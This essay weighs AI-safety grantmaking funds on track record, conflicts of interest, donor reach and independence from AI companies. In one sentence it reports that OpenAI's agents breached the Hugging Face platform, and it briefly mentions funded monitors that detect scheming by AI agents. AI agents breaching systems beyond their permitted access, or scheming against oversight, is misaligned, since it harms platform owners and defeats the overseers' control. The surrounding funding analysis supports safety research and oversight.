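The best independent evidence comes from Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors. In November 2023 it evaluated the LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and recommended both. It found that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. It also found that the fund responded slowly and kept limited records of its managers' reasons for making grants, mostly because applications had grown faster than the team's capacity.

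According to *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), the researchers spent about ten working days on each organization, much of that time on planning and correspondence. They read public reports and internal documents, and saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants and part of the reasoning behind the fund's own grants.

In one case, Longview had consulted two well-qualified advisers and an earlier funder, and had made some of the money conditional on the first year's performance. In an older case, it had forecast what the grantee would achieve, and the researchers found that the grantee did at least as well as predicted. Other files were less detailed, and one hardly discussed how large the grant should be. Unlike the LTFF, Longview had no fixed standard that a project had to meet.

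Townsend thought Longview's process had less room for improvement than the LTFF's, but he did not conclude that Longview's grants were better. Longview made fewer, larger grants and could spend longer on each. The LTFF was more likely to fund projects that nobody else would. Giving What We Can found no clear reason to prefer either fund and split its own money equally between them.

This evidence has two limitations. The researchers had limited expertise in catastrophic risks and had to take many technical premises on trust. They also had a conflict of interest, which Townsend disclosed near the top of his report. Giving What We Can had started the Longview fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written its public reports. It gave up that role partway through the evaluation, but it still belonged to the same legal entity as Longview's fund.

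The bigger limitation for the question of specialization is that both funds were broad. The LTFF made more AI grants than Longview's fund, so the comparison was between a more AI-heavy fund and a less AI-heavy one, and it didn't show that either was better.

It is also getting old. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed new evaluations of both funds among the next priorities, but both funds then announced that they were closing. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can's researchers approached eight candidates in 2026, and only Longview's nuclear fund was available and ready. They plan to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once it has a record to examine.

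Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* warns that the verdict on the LTFF does not apply to a new team, but it also says that pooled funds run by "specialised grantmakers" are generally the best way to support work on catastrophic risks. That term could equally describe a biosecurity expert at a broad fund or an AI researcher at the ARM Fund.

### Speed and published grants

The growth in applications helps explain the LTFF's slowness. Around 2020 it had five managers and received about 50 applications in each of three rounds a year, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Its grant count and acceptance rate for the sixteen months from January 2022 imply about 880 applications, or more than 650 a year. Applications had roughly quadrupled while most of the managers kept their other jobs. By late 2024 anyone could apply at any time, but Linch admitted that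 response times varied.

EA Funds has made speed a priority for the new fund but hasn't named a target. It says it won't publish numbers it isn't yet confident in. It promised a first quarterly report with performance figures before the end of 2026, and asked readers to judge it by those reports. No report seems to have appeared by early December.

Applicants can reach the ARM Fund through Lightcone Commons. Someone who applied just before the August 2026 deadline could expect an answer in about two months, while missing it slightly meant a wait of about five. For urgent cases, funders on Lightcone Commons can give trusted people a budget to spend immediately, and the next round can repay it.

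The ARM Fund has the weakest public record of the group, and its website is unreliable even on when it began making grants. In April 2025, its *Grants* page still listed "early 2024" as the hoped-for start, so evidently nobody had updated it for more than a year. Parikh had already described active grants by late 2024, so the fund's money may have overlapped with the LTFF's earlier than the site suggests.

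In March 2026 the ARM Fund was still promising details of its own grants, and it seems to have published none since. Its page lists twelve LTFF grants worth about $1.35 million, including $300,000 for the second run of SERI MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors and has become one of the field's leading training programmes. Funding it so early was impressive, but the managers picked these twelve favourites from hundreds of grants, so the list can't show how the typical grant turned out.

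The LTFF's public database and payout reports were better, though Giving What We Can wanted them to include more reasoning. Outsiders would still struggle to evaluate its grants, because many recipients were individuals with little online presence, and a project with no trace online may have failed or may have stayed private.

### Judging friends and colleagues

Specialists tend to know the people who apply to them. The first grant on the ARM Fund's list of past grants is $200,000 for computing resources for David Krueger's research group at Cambridge, and the ARM Fund describes Lauro Langosco, one of its five grantmakers, as Krueger's PhD student. The LTFF made that grant, and nothing suggests that Langosco was involved. If the group applied to the ARM Fund for another grant, he would be one of the best-informed people to judge the application, but he would also have a conflict of interest.

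The LTFF usually disclosed such ties and then decided case by case. In a reply to *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager said the fund had no very concrete policy yet but had been conservative about flagging possible conflicts. The managers discussed whether the person concerned should withdraw from voting, and had always agreed with that person's own view. Any manager could veto a grant, and the manager who replied thought this would stop grants that rested only on a conflicted colleague's word. But a veto helps only if another manager knows enough to object, and in such a small field the other managers may have the same friends.

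The problem came up again when the LTFF's managers sent most of their remaining money through Habryka's Lightcone Commons. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its fees, which could have come to about $140,000. A commenter on the announcement welcomed this but thought bias in who got the grants mattered more, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this bias inevitable and acceptable, as long as everyone recognized it. Donors to the ARM Fund have little way to recognize such bias without a list of grants.

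Full-time managers also have friends, but are less likely to run organizations that need money from the same funders. A broad fund could ask its biosecurity expert to check an AI grant, which would give it a more detached but less informed opinion.

Ties to AI companies are a separate worry. Linch wanted the LTFF to act as a counterweight to the companies, because many other big funders had investments in them or friends among their leaders. The ARM Fund similarly argued at its launch that the companies could not be the only guardians of safety. Yet in March 2026 it listed staff from frontier labs among its advisers. These advisers may well know which outside research would be most useful, but a donor who chose the fund for its independence has reason to ask whether they comment on applications from their employers' critics.

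## Whom does an AI-only fund reach, and what does a gift to it signal?

Even if the ARM Fund picks no better grants than a broad fund would, it could still be worth having if it brings in donors whom a broad fund would never reach. Its managers hoped for this from the start. In August 2023, Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, said they planned a separate programme for donors who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk from AI but had no interest in effective altruism or longtermism. (The EAIF is a sister fund that pays for building up the movement.)

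### Donors who worry about AI but are not longtermists

In late 2024, the managers described the intended donor more fully in replies to a reader. They wanted LTFF supporters to feel happy recommending the ARM Fund to friends, for example in tech, who worried about AI but would not or could not spend time investigating projects. They also expected the ARM Fund to give somewhat less weight than the LTFF to whether a catastrophe would kill everyone or only a very large number of people. That difference matters enormously to longtermists, because extinction would also prevent all future generations, but much less to someone who is mainly afraid for their family. On the ARM Fund's Every.org page, one donor explained a gift by writing, "I want to ensure that my son has a future."

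The LTFF was bad at finding such people. In their October 2023 job advertisement, Linch and colleagues said they didn't communicate much with donors or try to reach new ones. They thought the fund had probably lost gifts as a result, particularly from people less familiar with longtermism and AI risk. Parikh had also written, in an EA Funds update, that he had spent relatively little time on donors. So it is hard to know whether people didn't give because the broad remit put them off or because nobody had asked them, and a new name only helps with the first problem.

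The ARM Fund launched quietly and at first asked few people for donations. A year later Parikh thought it had not yet reached "product market fit", startup jargon for a product that enough people want. It has had some outside help from the *Donation guide* (2025), which suggests it to people who want to support AI safety and have up to $1,000 to give and less than an hour to spend on the decision. But Giving What We Can did not include it among the alternatives it suggested to donors in August 2026.

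The LTFF had some donors in tech. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called it his default place to give when he had no great specific opportunity. But he already knew the field well, so he is not the friend of a friend the ARM Fund had in mind.

### New money and moved money

Suppose an AI-only fund raises $1 million from people who would otherwise have spent it on themselves or given it to an opera house. This is counterfactual money, meaning that AI safety would not have received it without the fund. Linch estimated that $1 million pays for about ten researchers for a year at typical stipends.

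Suppose the same $1 million comes from people who would otherwise have given to a broad fund that spends three quarters of its money on AI. Funding for AI work then rises by at most $250,000, enough for two and a half researchers, and by less if the broad fund's managers offset the change. If the donors would have given to another AI-only fund with the same aims, funding for AI work hardly rises at all, even though the fund's accounts look the same in all these cases.

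A mixture of new and redirected money is more likely. If 30% of the money were new and the rest came from donors to the broad fund, AI work would gain $300,000 from the new money and up to $175,000 from the rest. Most of the benefit would come from the minority who were new donors, so the managers would do better to look for more of them than to persuade LTFF donors to switch.

The same question applies to donation matching. In the summer of 2023, Open Philanthropy stopped giving the LTFF fixed grants and instead offered $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. A $1,000 gift therefore put $3,000 into the fund. But Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote in the same EA Funds update that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other longtermist grants. The extra $2,000 mostly came from money for those grants, and the donor was in effect deciding which managers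 would spend it. This was still an improvement because, as Linch and calebp pointed out, an extra dollar from the public under the old arrangement might have led Open Philanthropy to give the LTFF a dollar less.

The ARM Fund could find out how much of its money is new by asking donors what they would have done otherwise, or by checking how many had given to the LTFF before. It has published neither figure.

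### What the funds have raised

In mid-2023 the public was giving the LTFF about $120,000 a month, less than the year before. EA Funds partly blamed the fall in tech stocks and cryptocurrency. If that is right, much of the LTFF's money already came from people with tech wealth, the new audience the ARM Fund was supposed to reach.

Then the managers appealed for help. They had raised about $1.1 million for the LTFF by 13 September, and by 21 December donors had given the roughly $1.75 million needed to use up the whole match, about three times the earlier monthly rate. Some donors surely brought forward gifts they would have made anyway, and the match itself was attractive. But the LTFF raised this money under its old name and remit, so asking clearly helped. The ARM Fund launched six days after the match ran out.

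Little is publicly known about the ARM Fund's own fundraising. The only large gift on public record is the $530,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended from Jaan Tallinn in 2024. Tallinn had already funded AI safety work for years, and that round focused mostly on AI, so very little of this money was new to the cause. Neither the ARM Fund nor the LTFF appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant lists for 2025 and 2026.

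| Fund | When | Money | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | Mid-2023 | About $120,000 a month | The public |
| LTFF | Summer to 21 December 2023 | About $1.75 million, plus a $3.5 million match | The public and Open Philanthropy |
| ARM Fund | 2024 | $530,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| ARM Fund | July 2026 | About $2 million planned for one grant round | Not published |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | 2025 | $1.5 million | 2,171 donors |
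| Transformative AI Fund | August 2026 | About $1 million to start with | Mainly the LTFF's remaining money |

The ARM Fund planned to spend $2 million through *Lightcone Commons*, which suggests it had raised far more than Tallinn's gift. The rest could have come from hundreds of software engineers or from one wealthy friend of the managers. The fund has not published the total it raised, the number of donors or a breakdown of gifts by size.

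Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund has a broad remit and still attracted more than 2,000 donors, which is some evidence that breadth doesn't scare off the public. The figures in Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025) work out at about $690 per donor. The donors may well have been committed effective altruists, though, since Giving What We Can helped to promote the fund.

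### Do people give more when they can choose the purpose?

Catherine Eckel, David Herberich and Jonathan Meer tested how the option to direct a gift affects giving in *A Field Experiment on Directed Giving at a Public University*. The university asked some of its former students to give to an unrestricted annual fund. It asked others to do the same, but also let them direct some or all of the gift to the college where they had studied. The option had no effect on how many people gave. Donors who had the option gave significantly more, although very few of them used it.

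People seem to like having control over a gift even when they don't exercise it, so the ARM Fund's "AI" label might bring larger gifts from existing supporters. For the same reason, the LTFF may have lost money by refusing earmarked gifts, even if earmarking would not have changed its grants. But the argument that an AI-only fund recruits new donors depends on more people giving, and the experiment found no increase in the number who gave.

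I would not lean on it too heavily.

The graduates had no objection to the annual fund, but someone who finds longtermism strange may refuse to give to a longtermist fund. A test of the ARM Fund's case would show an AI-only fund to one group of people in tech and a broad fund to a similar group, then count how many in each group gave.

### Who notices a gift?

A gift to the ARM Fund is also clearer evidence that a donor cares about AI than a gift to a broad fund, which could reflect concern about AI, concern about pandemics or simply trust in the managers. But a small gift is a weak signal, and the LTFF's managers found that most donors wanted to defer to them anyway. A donor with a specific view, such as that policy work needs more money than interpretability, would tell the managers more in a short email.

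If other donors and the public see a gift to an AI-only fund, they may take it as a sign that AI risk is a concern in its own right, one that ordinary people can share without accepting a whole philosophy. Longview mentioned its 2,000 donors in the title of its appeal, presumably because having many donors reassures new ones. The ARM Fund has no comparable number to show. In April 2026, its Every.org page displayed three named donors and a birthday fundraiser that had collected $120.

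The signal could matter most to researchers. As Linch pointed out, AI companies pay for a large share of technical safety research by their internal teams, and someone hoping for a job at one of them may hesitate to criticize it. A researcher who knows that outside money exists can be blunter. But the ARM Fund has no open call for applications and no published list of its own grants, so a researcher thinking of leaving a company would struggle to learn that its money was available. A visible fund with an open application form, like the Transformative AI Fund, is a better signal to researchers that they can get outside money.

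### How independent is the money?

ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that AI companies gain from faster development, so they may play down serious risks, or favour safety measures and regulations that help their own finances. Outside researchers are freer to disagree with them. The ARM Fund also argues that companies prefer research that suits their strengths, such as testing large current models, and neglect work such as alignment theory and interpretability on small models. It adds that they hire established researchers more readily than they train newcomers.

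The ARM Fund contrasts itself with the AI Safety Fund, an industry-backed fund set up in October 2023. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, that fund has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The ARM Fund complained that the AI Safety Fund mostly paid for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and tests of dangerous capabilities.

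Its later grants were somewhat broader. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes 11 grantees sharing more than $5 million. They include Apollo Research, for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the California Institute of Technology, for detecting biological threats. This work is useful, but it still looks closer to the companies' immediate needs than alignment theory does. The fund's management has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, administered the fund until announcing its own closure in June 2025. Since then the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint body, has managed it directly.

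Tallinn, the ARM Fund's only publicly known large donor, also gave to the AI Safety Fund, and he led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021. The ARM Fund's money is independent in that no AI company provides it or decides how to spend it, but the fund's donors may still have a stake in those companies.

This will matter more if AI company staff and shareholders become the main donors to AI safety. Employees don't give on their company's behalf, and some give precisely because they are worried about what it is building. But an employee with unsold shares would lose money if a grantee persuaded a government to halt the next model, and the people running a fund that relied on such donors would know this.

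Some evidence suggests that investors in AI companies will fund groups that oppose those companies' work. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, another early Anthropic investor, for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to stop the development of the most powerful systems. Two years earlier, Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz's money could not go to such campaigns. We can't infer from two donors how thousands of newly rich engineers will behave, but a stake in an AI company evidently doesn't stop every investor from funding these campaigns.

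AI safety funding also rises and falls with the AI industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects much of the next round of philanthropic money to depend on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. If AI valuations collapse, so could the budget for scrutinizing AI companies. Small donors on ordinary salaries are only a tiny hedge against this. At their 2025 rate of giving, Longview's 2,171 donors would need 24 years to match Redwood's grant.

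### Giving before the wave

*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) set off much of the discussion about this money. Ransohoff estimates that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion when she wrote in May 2026. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and the company has matched its employees' donations on unusually generous terms. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, put the increase at roughly $40 billion a year. Total American giving is about $600 billion, according to *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*.

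Much of this giving may never happen. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that rich people have tended to give away only 1–1.5% a year, even during campaigns urging them to give more, while Ransohoff assumes around 10%. The two rates may not be quite comparable, because hers seems to apply to money already set aside for philanthropy. The same contributor also thinks her total could be far too low. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* points out that founders and employees may not honour their pledges, or may leave the money in donor-advised funds, accounts that give a tax deduction now and let the donor choose charities later. The OpenAI Foundation is a firmer source because, according to the same essay, it would probably have to pay out 5% a year. On $220 billion, that is $11 billion, less than a third of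 Ransohoff's low estimate.

Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) is more sceptical still. It recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott, and expects this wave to be less transformative than people think. That may be right for American charity as a whole but wrong for AI safety, a field so small that even 1% of the low estimate, or $370 million a year, could transform it. Funding for the field is already growing quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round, and the final total was $63.64 million.

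EA Funds based its case for the Transformative AI Fund on the large donations it expects to come. It argues that large donors need organizations that can hire people and run projects, that AI safety has too few of them, and that new ones take time to build. Most start with small grants, so someone has to make those grants before the large donations arrive. Ransohoff thinks the 12–18 months after her essay, a period ending between May and November 2027, will matter disproportionately. EA Funds also points to Coefficient Giving, which raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects more money later.

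EA Funds was asking for donations when it made this argument, and the GiveWell comparison is loose, since an established health charity can absorb a sudden increase far more easily than two people with a pilot project. The point about small grants is stronger. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants worldwide and will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. Spread across 60 people, that is about $17 million each, or nearly 700 grants of $25,000 a year, so most will look for larger grants to make.

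For someone with $1,000 to give, this favours giving soon, to work that is too small, too early or too critical of AI companies to interest the new donors. Twenty-five such people can together fund a $25,000 pilot. If the wave of new donors comes, the same $1,000 may add very little in 2028.

A new organization that hired staff expecting a much larger second grant could run out of money within a year if that grant doesn't come. A donor who doubts the forecasts should therefore prefer projects that are worth having even without further funding, such as a finished paper, a training course or a few months of a researcher's time.
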